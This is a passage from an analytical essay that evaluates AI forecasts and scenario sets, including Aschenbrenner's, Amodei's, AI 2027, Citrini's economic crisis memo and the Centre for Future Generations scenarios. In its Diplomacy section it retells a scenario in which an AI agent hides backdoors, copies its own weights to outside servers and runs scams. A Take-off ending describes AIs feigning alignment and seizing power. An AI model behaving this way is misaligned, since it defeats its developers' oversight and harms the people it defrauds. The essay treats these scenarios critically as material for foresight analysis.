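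The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes AI taking over AI research. Companies could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, which would only have to speed up progress tenfold to fit a decade of better algorithms into a year. Aschenbrenner's main worry is that they would all share the same computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also treats this as one of the strongest objections. Aschenbrenner replies that AI would plan experiments better and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. Their guess is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it is informal, and only the top of the range reaches tenfold without further gains.

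His friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading companies' progress, if extra researchers are so valuable. They may contribute little because they lack the companies' computers, an explanation that would support the objection.

Partial automation is another obstacle. If AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Automating 70% of the work makes research 3.3 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup requires automating 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning but expects the last skills AI lacks to delay the acceleration by only a couple of years.

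The rest of his argument is political. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. In *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will therefore take charge of building it by 2027 or 2028, in an effort like the Manhattan Project. He says he is describing what will happen, but most of his reasons are about why it should happen. For example, he argues that private companies can't keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a weapon.

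Aschenbrenner argues that governments can move suddenly, citing Congress's approval of trillions of dollars within weeks in early 2020. His other precedent was slower, since Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939 and the full-scale project began only in December 1941. A government can spend money faster than it can merge rival companies and move their researchers to a secure site. Aschenbrenner admits that the government may act late and clumsily, and he leaves open when the project will start, which allies will join and whether it will be competent.

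Aschenbrenner takes the AI race as given. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he doesn't seriously consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. The critique draws on securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a security matter by describing it as one. In this view, officials who believe his prediction of a race could help to start it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats stability among competing powers as a precondition for benefiting from AI, whereas Aschenbrenner expects stability to come from an American lead.

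In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that the government project would also need AI to remain controllable. He finds the computing and energy forecasts more convincing than the political ones, because Aschenbrenner expected a security response but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei starts where Aschenbrenner's technical argument ends, assuming that "powerful AI" will arrive reasonably soon and asking what it could do in the following 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also assumes that the AI is aligned, because otherwise "we're back to talking about risks".

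Amodei asks what more intelligence can achieve when other things are scarce. Its returns may diminish, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the physical world (cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is), missing data, problems too complex for anyone to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

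He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, partly because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another reason is that many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool.

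Both observations have other explanations. A scientist who makes one discovery gets more funding and better students for the next, and an overlooked idea looks obvious only in hindsight. Amodei's examples therefore make a large acceleration believable, but they don't show that it would be tenfold.

He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are compatible if every experiment takes some minimum time, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 a year. AI could run thousands of projects side by side, but few would finish in the first year.

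His confidence falls as he moves away from the laboratory. He is hopeful about growth in poor countries, where his "dream scenario" is 20% a year. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa:

$2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400

That is close to China's present level, as he says, but reaching it takes the full ten years. After five years the figure is only about $5,000, and population growth would lower both figures. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy. He proposes that democracies gain a lead in AI, deny rivals advanced chips and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. This might produce an "eternal 1991", the lasting advantage for democracy that many people expected when the Soviet Union fell. But he calls democracy's triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

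Amodei's later writing deals with the risks that the essay set aside. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Even four waits of 90 days would take only about a year, so the proposal is compatible with his timetable for medicine. But it changes how a reader should understand the essay, because Amodei now describes what people would have to do before its starting assumption could hold.

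### Two chief executives, one pattern

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter one that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published a few weeks earlier. Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both:

- *Self-exemption.* The writer rejects the role of prophet, then makes prophecies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets before predicting the end of most diseases.
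- *Teleological naturalisation.* The writer presents AI as the next stage of history instead of the result of choices by companies and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age".
- *Qualified acknowledgment.* The writer admits a risk and immediately absorbs it into an optimistic story, as Altman does with lost jobs.
- *Implicit indispensability.* The writer hardly mentions his company, but describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like it.

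The two companies are rivals with different cultures and have reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the pattern they share comes at least partly from the position they occupy. The description is useful, particularly of the second operation. That operation hides driving uncertainties, because a reader who has accepted that AI is simply the next age won't ask what could prevent it.

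The explanation is harder to establish from two texts. Barkett accepts that imitation may have played a part, and that a close reading can't show whether readers were persuaded. It also needs a comparison group. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI when he wrote, yet he too calls his account a mere description and treats a chain of human decisions as inevitable. If people outside the companies write in the same way, the position of chief executive can't be the whole explanation. (He had, however, just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he wasn't a disinterested outsider either.)

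Barkett sensibly counts a caveat as real caution, rather than a rhetorical gesture, only if it narrows the claims that follow. Some of Amodei's caveats do this. He makes firm predictions about medicine but only conditional ones about democracy, although Barkett describes "eternal 1991" as a projection of permanent victory. Barkett also gives the range of Amodei's speed-ups as 10 to 1,000 times, but a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years is a speed-up of 100 to 200 times.

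### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has to satisfy regulators, reorganise its work and find out where the system fails. These steps take time however good the model is, so governments, courts and companies can adjust as they did to earlier technologies. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces their emphasis on diffusion to a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding about how technologies spread between and within economies.

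According to the essay, AI could eventually automate most mental work, just as machines now do most physical work. People would then spend more of their time controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

Slow adoption by customers isn't enough to support the whole argument, though, because a company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to claim that progress inside the laboratory depends on slow feedback from the outside world. Whether it does is the driving uncertainty that they settle in advance, and it corresponds to the takeoff question on RAND's list.

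### Capability and adoption in 2026

AI capability rose quickly in 2026. METR reported in November that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about which calculations no efficient method can approximate well.

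Businesses changed more slowly. According to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December, a quarter of American businesses used AI, although the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter, 16% of American employees used it at work every day. McKinsey found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. The Census and Gallup figures count how many firms and people use AI, so they show little about how much work it does for them. The leading AI companies' revenue grew rapidly, which suggests faster change.

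Neither set of numbers settles whether to expect rapid change. AI depends least on the outside world in proofs and software, because a computer can check the answer in seconds. Success there doesn't show that AI can learn equally fast in a hospital. Slow business adoption is equally poor evidence against a fast takeoff, which could begin inside a single company while adoption elsewhere was still slow.

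### What the two teams dispute

Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams reached a similar conclusion at a workshop in July 2025, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and failed. They published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

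Both teams hold that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By this they mean systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply, including learning new tasks and working with one another. Both also accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. They expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

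The two sides disagree mainly about whether strong AGI could be developed in the laboratory. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think companies can build it there, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. In late 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

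Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came only eleven months after they published, although a mathematical proof isn't an experiment.

The speed of AI research is better evidence on the dispute than test scores or business surveys. In Asterisk, both teams predicted that automating part of the research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the parts still done by people would limit the pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026 still fits that prediction, though a sustained tenfold acceleration would not. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one.

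The other thing to watch is how long AI keeps failing at messy everyday work. The *AI 2027* team expects these failures to disappear within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Both teams agree about the next few years, but the *AI 2027* team expects this gradual period to end suddenly, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why it should.

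The teams agree more on policy. They want outside audits, whistleblower protection and no AI control of critical systems, and they regard rapid, secret AI self-improvement as dangerous. A government could act on these points without deciding which team is right about strong AGI.

### Which readers each essay unsettles

Evidence conflicts on whether Aschenbrenner's essay was new to readers in Silicon Valley. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a synthesis of high-level conversations there, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in AI there had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. But Aschenbrenner remembers the idea surprising his friends in San Francisco. They had probably already absorbed his technical forecast but not its political consequences. For people elsewhere the forecast was new, though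 it didn't convince all of them. A reviewer for Nautilus came away understanding San Francisco better, if not AI.

Amodei wrote partly for people who already expected powerful AI. He gave those who imagined an overnight transformation reasons to think experiments and human institutions would slow it down, and those preoccupied with disaster a concrete picture of success. He asked readers to assume that such AI is coming, so those who doubt it can admire the picture without changing their minds.

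*AI as Normal Technology* most challenges technology companies and the readers who follow them closely, because it questions whether a laboratory breakthrough would change much outside the laboratory. For many economists and officials, it confirms the default future of gradual change. It may have surprised readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, who might have expected them to treat AI mainly as hype.

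### The verdicts

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* would meet the differentiation criterion better as a pair than either does alone, since they rest on different answers to the takeoff question. But a reader who read only those two could easily fall into the either-or thinking that Gall and colleagues warn about.

| Test | *Situational Awareness* | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
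|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Partly met: the technical steps follow from one another, but a government that starts late has no clear way to build the project in time | Partly met: medical progress has causes and limits, but the essay gives thin reasons why a temporary democratic lead would last | Met: obstacles inside and outside the laboratory explain why change is slow |
| Driving uncertainties | Partly met: Aschenbrenner names the data shortage and several political unknowns, but treats the race as settled | Partly met: Amodei openly sets aside the arrival and alignment of AI, but doesn't follow up other answers | Partly met: the authors name self-improvement as a sign that they may be wrong, but don't develop the future in which it happens |
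| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met, through the government project. Others: met, because it gave them figures they had to answer | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met, through the limits on speed. Others: partly met, because it assumes what they doubt | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: met, because it separates ability from effect. Others: partly met, because it confirms gradual change but predicts a very large one |
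| Traceability | Partly met: readers can check the trends, but the political dates rest on analogies | Partly met: the reasoning is clear, but the size of the speed-up is a guess | Met: readers can follow the argument from earlier technologies to AI and know what would count against it |
| Differentiation | Not met: there is one main course | Not met: there is one main course | Not met: there is one main course |

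## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis, an economic scenario

In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), AI does what its customers ask, and the economy breaks down because too few people still earn enough to buy things. Citrini Research is a small firm that sells analysis to investors. Its founder, James van Geelen, and the investor Alap Shah, who suggested the idea, published the piece on Substack on 22 February 2026 in the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028.

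*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction", so it is exploratory. James van Geelen, who co-wrote it, later said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that the scenario had a 10–15% chance of happening, according to the transcript in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

### From software to mortgages

In the story, better coding tools let companies build software they used to rent. Software firms have to cut prices, and those that charge per employee also lose revenue whenever a client cuts staff. One of them, ServiceNow, lays off 15% of its workforce in October 2026 and spends the savings on AI. By early 2027, AI agents do much of people's shopping. They compare every price and avoid card fees, so delivery apps, estate agents and payment companies lose income that depended on customers' habits and impatience.

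Professionals who lose their jobs take worse ones, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies that investors had bought with borrowed money then start to default on their loans, and life insurers turn out to have put households' savings into such loans. The stock market crashes in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak, and lenders have begun to doubt the safest part of a $13 trillion mortgage market. Congress is still arguing about payments to displaced workers.

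### Did a Substack post move the market?

Rennison (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* that the post had millions of views within days. Van Geelen put the figure at 30 million. On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after publication, the S&P 500 fell about 1%. Towfighi reported in CNN's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* that the Dow Jones index fell 823 points, or 1.66%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

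The other causes were substantial. President Trump had just announced new tariffs. IBM had its worst day since 2000, but *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) connects that fall with Anthropic's announcement that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language important to IBM's business. For some time, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might displace. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the post. The index regained 0.8% on the Tuesday after the post.

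The share prices of companies named in the story are better evidence of its influence. Visa, Mastercard, DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone all fell sharply that Monday, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*. Even these falls don't isolate the story's effect, because van Geelen wrote it in response to that year's price movements and so used companies that investors already considered vulnerable. He told Odd Lots that he would have left out individual companies if he had known how many people would read the piece.

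People on both sides of the argument had money at stake. Citrini Research made its name partly by recommending companies that build AI infrastructure, which prosper in the scenario while most others suffer. According to GMT8 Press, Citrini said it had not bet against the companies it named, but outsiders can't easily check that. Shah is chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management. The most detailed rebuttal came from Citadel Securities, a market maker, which earns money by buying and selling shares with other investors. These interests are a good reason to check everyone's reasoning, and the central claim can be checked with arithmetic alone.

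### Where the money goes

The story runs on a loop:

1. AI gets better and cheaper.
2. Companies use it to replace white-collar staff.
3. Those workers spend less.
4. Companies that sell to consumers earn less.
5. They buy more AI to protect their profits, which pays for further improvement.

Citrini Research says the loop has "no natural brake". The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps. A person who loses a salary will spend less, but total spending won't fall unless other people fail to increase their spending enough to make up for it. Whatever a buyer pays becomes somebody's income, so an economy's total output, total income and total spending are always equal.

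Citrini Research illustrates the loop with a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Half of the $30 million saved on wages goes to AI suppliers, who spend some of it on chips, electricity and staff. The other half goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The effect on demand therefore depends on what the recipients do with the money.

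In a hypothetical economy that produces goods worth 100, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. Both groups spend everything they earn, the owners partly on new machines. Then AI lets companies make the same goods while paying 10 less in wages.

Suppose the owners put the extra 10 in the bank and nobody borrows it. Workers spend 50 and owners 40, which leaves goods worth 10 on the shelves. National accounts count unsold goods as investment, so measured output is still 100 at first. But companies then produce less, pay less in wages and sell less again. If wages are now half of output and owners keep spending 40, the fall stops when:

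output = 0.5 × output + 40, so output = 80

Workers now earn 40, and owners also earn 40, the same as before AI arrived. By leaving their gain unspent, the owners have lost it. Other choices lead to different results:

| What happens to the 10 | Workers spend | Owners spend | Where output settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners save it all | 50, falling to 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Owners save half | 50, falling to 45 | 45 | 90 |
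| Owners spend or invest it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Government taxes it and pays it to workers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Companies cut prices by 10% | 50 | 40 | 100, because 90 now buys what 100 used to |

Workers lose out in every row except the fourth, but demand falls only in the first two. Citrini Research must therefore explain why owners would leave much of their gain unspent, and why neither lower prices nor the government would make up the shortfall in spending.

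In the story, workers' share of American GDP drops from 56% in 2024 to 46%, about 16 times as fast as the real decline of 8 percentage points over the previous 50 years. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion. At that size, a drop of ten percentage points takes $3.25 trillion a year from workers. The biggest data-centre builders in the story are "still" investing $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year, which is at most $150 billion more than Citadel's figure for 2026. That increase would absorb less than 5% of what workers lose, and Citrini Research doesn't explain what happens to the rest.

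The scenario uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Such output can't last, because companies soon stop making what they can't sell. Either somebody buys the output, in which case demand hasn't collapsed, or output falls and there is much less gain for anyone to receive. The scenario is inconsistent about which of these happens. Real GDP shrinks for two quarters by mid-2027, yet a year later "the output is still there", and the owners of computing power have become enormously rich. In a shrinking economy, their gains would have to come at the expense of workers or other owners.

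The employment figures also make a long slump hard to explain. Citadel gives an unemployment rate of 4.28% in early 2026. If the labour force stays the same size, a rise to 10.2% cuts employment by about 6%:

(100 − 10.2) ÷ (100 − 4.28) ≈ 0.94

Output per worker would have to grow by only 2.8% a year to make up for this by June 2028. In the scenario, productivity grows faster than at any time since the 1950s, so the economy could well be producing more than in 2026. A recession is still possible if people work fewer hours or leave the labour force, but Citrini Research would need to say that this happens.

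### Could debt supply the missing cause?

The economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI may wipe out whole industries, but not that this would reduce overall demand. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he argues that higher productivity would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. He can't think of a technology that caused an economic crisis while it was spreading. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

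Krugman allows one exception. If the losers carry heavy debts, they may cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for this, but it resembles the second half of Citrini's story, where professionals keep up their mortgage payments by giving up almost everything else. A family that earns 60 and owes 15 in debt payments has 45 left. If its pay falls to 50, it has 35 left, so a 17% pay cut becomes a 22% cut in other spending. Falling prices help less than usual, because the debt stays the same.

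This is the best available repair, but it doesn't fit the order of events. The recession is under way by the second quarter of 2027, while the software loans start to default in the third and the crash comes in November. The defaults can make the recession worse but can't have started it. New claims for unemployment benefit also surge only in the third quarter, and well-paid workers live on savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Household debt could have reduced spending earlier, but Citrini Research gives no figures to show that this outweighed the owners' gains.

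### The other rebuttals and van Geelen's replies

Frank Flight, who wrote Citadel's rebuttal, argues that a surge in measured output alongside a collapse in demand "violates accounting identities". He is right, but those identities allow a recession in which output, income and spending all fall together. Flight also says that a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all human labour. That is too strong, since output in the invented economy falls by a fifth after workers lose only a sixth of their wages. His stronger point is that companies and their owners reinvest, distribute or spend their profits, and pay tax on them.

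In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht, another economist, makes the related point that markets normally dampen shocks. He accepts that downward spirals happen but wants a specific reason why prices wouldn't stop this one. He complains that Citrini "freezes the economy at step one" by never asking what happens to the price of the work that AI takes over.

*Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a critique on LessWrong, applies this to AI itself. It argues that a company that replaces $100 of labour with $70 of AI will soon pay $7 for that AI and then 70 cents, so most of the saving must end up as profit or lower prices. The critique still agrees that shares in companies outside AI could do badly. For example, when a delivery app loses its fees, the gain goes to its customers rather than its shareholders.

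The falling wage share in Citrini's scenario has a historical precedent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers can evidently miss out on the gains from new technology for decades. But the British economy kept growing, so the pause is not a precedent for the scenario's collapse.

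The critics also doubt that events would move as fast as the scenario describes. Flight expects adoption to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. He adds that if companies rushed to replace people, the price of computing power would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI again. Van Geelen replied on Odd Lots that the S-curve describes how many people use a technology, while the tools they already have keep improving. Nobody had to adopt spellcheck, he said, because it arrived inside software that people already used. His point is fair for individuals but weaker for American companies, which were still adopting AI only gradually late in 2026. On computing costs, he said that the price of a given mental task had fallen by a factor of perhaps 10 to 30 in a year.

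Flight's evidence included an 11% annual rise in job advertisements for software engineers. Van Geelen answered that some of these are for AI engineers, whose products may replace other workers. Both could be right, since a rise in hiring now doesn't show how those engineers' work will affect employment later.

Van Geelen says his central forecast is closer to his critics' view than to the scenario. He thinks the disruption will probably take 5 to 15 years, rather than two or three as in the scenario. The extra time matters because people could retrain, owners could find new investments and governments could act.

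### Policy and the questions the story leaves closed

Joe Weisenthal, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that a more productive economy gives a government more to redistribute. In the story, federal revenue is 12% below forecast because the tax system relies on wages, and Congress can't agree on a replacement. A delay of some months is believable, but a longer one is harder to accept because the government readily ran large deficits during Covid, a precedent mentioned in the story itself. The government could also borrow any money that owners leave unspent.

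Van Geelen agreed with Weisenthal but wanted governments to work out in advance what to monitor and how to respond. Two days after the scenario was published, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah went further and called for a tax on windfall gains from AI. The tax might be hard to collect. A reader of the LessWrong critique argued that AI's profits could escape tax more easily than wages do.

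Citrini Research thus highlights two driving uncertainties, how quickly AI spreads and how quickly governments respond. It treats several others as settled: AI keeps improving exponentially, computing power is never scarce enough to slow it, and owners' spending never makes up for lost wages. Nobody in the story has trouble controlling AI, although the LessWrong critique argues that its AIs are smarter than nearly all humans, so a takeoff should be under way, and that its pace makes *AI 2027* look "painfully slow".

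### The verdicts

Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* is a reply to Citrini's memo, also written as if from 2028. It starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Bloch calls the pessimistic case "internally consistent", which is too generous, but the two memos together provide the contrast that Citrini's lacks on its own.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Not met | The losses of software and payment companies have causes, but the recession depends on owners leaving their gains unspent for no stated reason, and output both falls and is "still there" |
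| Driving uncertainties | Partly met | The story shows why the speed of diffusion and the policy response matter, but doesn't develop other answers, and it fixes what happens to prices and profits |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: met. Others: partly met | The first group, especially investors, got good reasons to doubt that successful AI would lift the whole market. The second saw how layoffs could reach insurers and safe mortgages, but had to accept very rapid change |
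| Traceability | Partly met | Readers can follow the chain of events, but real figures and invented headlines stand side by side, and key estimates have no source |
| Differentiation | Not met | There is one story |

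## Scenario sets from the Centre for Future Generations and the UK government

Citrini's crisis memo did not include a contrasting future, so a critic wrote one. Two organisations have tried to provide the contrast themselves by using foresight research methods to build sets of AI futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *Advanced AI* mainly for policymakers. It presents five scenarios with two endings each. In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, developed five scenarios for 2030, and it updated them in June 2026. Both sets are exploratory, and neither gives probabilities.

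### How morphological analysis works

Both teams used morphological analysis. In this method, the analyst lists the factors that matter and the states each one can take, forms every possible combination, and discards those that contain incompatible states. Morphological analysis only checks whether two states are compatible, while cross-impact balance analysis also measures how strongly one state promotes another.

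Nine yes/no factors give 2⁹ = 512 possible futures, which is too many to read one by one, so analysts compare the factors in pairs. Nine factors form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, so 144 judgements cover all 512 futures. Ruling out one combination removes a quarter of the futures, or 128, so a single doubtful judgement can exclude many futures from further analysis.

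### Rules and judgement in the European set

The Centre for Future Generations describes its procedure in detail. It started with 25 factors (the published list has only 22) and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. They cover useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), a state-backed race between the United States and China, and a binding international safety agreement.

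The team published four exclusions:

- a state-backed race without automated AI research
- unsolved alignment without automated AI research
- a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless there is an international agreement
- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse

If these were the only exclusions, 210 combinations would survive. Research, alignment and the race have eight combinations, of which five remain. The front-runner, the lead and the agreement have seven left out of eight, and open models and guardrails have three out of four. Useful agents can still be present or absent:

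5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The team reduced the survivors to about ten stories by discussing which differences mattered to policymakers. Most of the important choices were therefore judgements.

| Step | What the rules settled | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choose factors | Nothing | Which nine to keep |
| Define states | Whether a case passes a threshold, such as AI research becoming three times as fast | Where to set the threshold |
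| Combine them | All 512 combinations | Nothing |
| Exclude some | Which combinations contain a banned pair or triplet | Which pairs and triplets to ban |
| Group the rest | Nothing | Which stories to tell |
| Revise | Nothing | Which objections to accept |

The team openly explains some of these choices. It left out a scenario with powerful open models and no misuse because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely". A minister who used the set to consider banning open models would therefore see more of the harms a ban would prevent than of the benefits it would remove.

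Two of the published rules contain mistakes. The notation for the open-model exclusion rules out the combination with failed guardrails, which the team meant to keep. The centre also defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. Only the first definition supports the related exclusion, because an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone if it is less than a year ahead of China. The mistakes may not have affected the stories, but anyone who applied the rules as written would get a different set.

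Twenty outside experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then commented on drafts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to war, but added a second ending after experts described a long standoff instead. It added another ending when Chinese companies released competitive open models. Both changes widened the range of endings, but they came from conversations with experts and the news rather than from the analysis of combinations.

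### Five scenarios, ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. The team built the scenarios using morphological analysis because it can handle more than two dimensions, so these two variables serve only as a guide for readers. Özcan and colleagues concede that the axes are "not precisely defined". The four assumptions stated at the start of each scenario are more informative, and the table condenses them.

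| Scenario | Main assumptions | Ending A | Ending B | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and funding run short, and AI agents stay unreliable | A bright winter: AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Decentralised mayhem: criminals use open models for cyberattacks | Whether one last huge training run succeeds |
| Big AI | Computing power decides who leads, and a few American companies dominate | The agent economy: Europe builds a competitor | Silicon blackmail: American companies start to leave Europe | How far abroad American limits on open models reach |
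| Diplomacy | Alignment lags behind capability until an incident prompts cooperation | Licensed utopia: a treaty regulates aligned AI | Unstable pause: an American–Chinese agreement weakens | Whether researchers can tell what AI is thinking |
| Arms race | Both powers see AI as decisive, and neither can verify what the other is doing | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a blockade ends in an uneasy truce | Whether China invades or blockades |
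| Take-off | AI takes over its own development, and rivalry overrides safety | The cognitive revolution: AI runs a prosperous world | Loss of control: AI systems seize power in 2032 | Whether the AI systems were aligned all along |

The two Take-off endings show uncertainty particularly well. They share every event until early 2030, when most safety researchers believe they have solved alignment. The researchers are roughly right in one ending, while in the other the AI systems have been pretending to be aligned, and the people in the story have the same evidence in both. The endings of *AI 2027* instead diverge at a committee vote that everyone involved can see.

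The two Arms race endings diverge less convincingly. In both, the Chinese president makes the same offer and the United States refuses it. A month later, China lands troops in one ending and sends ships in the other, but the centre does not explain why.

### Diplomacy, link by link

In Diplomacy, a company called FrontierAI releases an AI agent named Nova in September 2027. Months earlier, Nova had hidden backdoors in the company's systems while helping its engineers with cybersecurity. A customer now asks it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. The copy of Nova serving that customer finds a backdoor, sends the model's weights to rented servers and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before the company and American authorities shut it down. Within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas.

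The Centre for Future Generations gives causes for most of Nova's escape. Nova's training rewarded the pursuit of long-term goals, company rules kept getting in its way, and high demand led FrontierAI to run copies on less secure computers. But each copy starts with no memory of the others, and the Centre doesn't explain how a new copy found a backdoor that an old one had hidden. One possible explanation is that identical copies look in the same places.

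The political response has a weaker cause. Governments pool research money, the American president asks companies to pause new releases, and the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline, all after a theft smaller than many ordinary frauds. The scenario openly assumes that a crisis leads to cooperation, but it doesn't explain why it would.

Take-off makes it look even less certain how governments would respond to a warning. In this scenario, terrorists use an AI model to help create a virus, and a few travellers die. Governments tighten controls on laboratories, but companies keep releasing superintelligent AI. The contrast may be reasonable, since Nova acted on its own and the economy in Take-off already depends on AI. Even so, the government response is clearly a driving uncertainty, and the nine factors cover only whether it results in an agreement.

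The technical side of the endings is better explained. In the good ending, researchers learn to detect deception and soon have a reliable way to stop AI from scheming. In the other, companies adopt models that no longer reason in readable text, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The good ending also includes a treaty with a 25% tax on AI, and the revenue is divided among member countries according to population and need. The centre doesn't explain why the United States and China would agree to share so much of their companies' income.

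### The British scenarios and their revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the office published it only in April 2025. The team grouped 27 smaller questions into five driving uncertainties, which the office calls "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. Two extreme answers to each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

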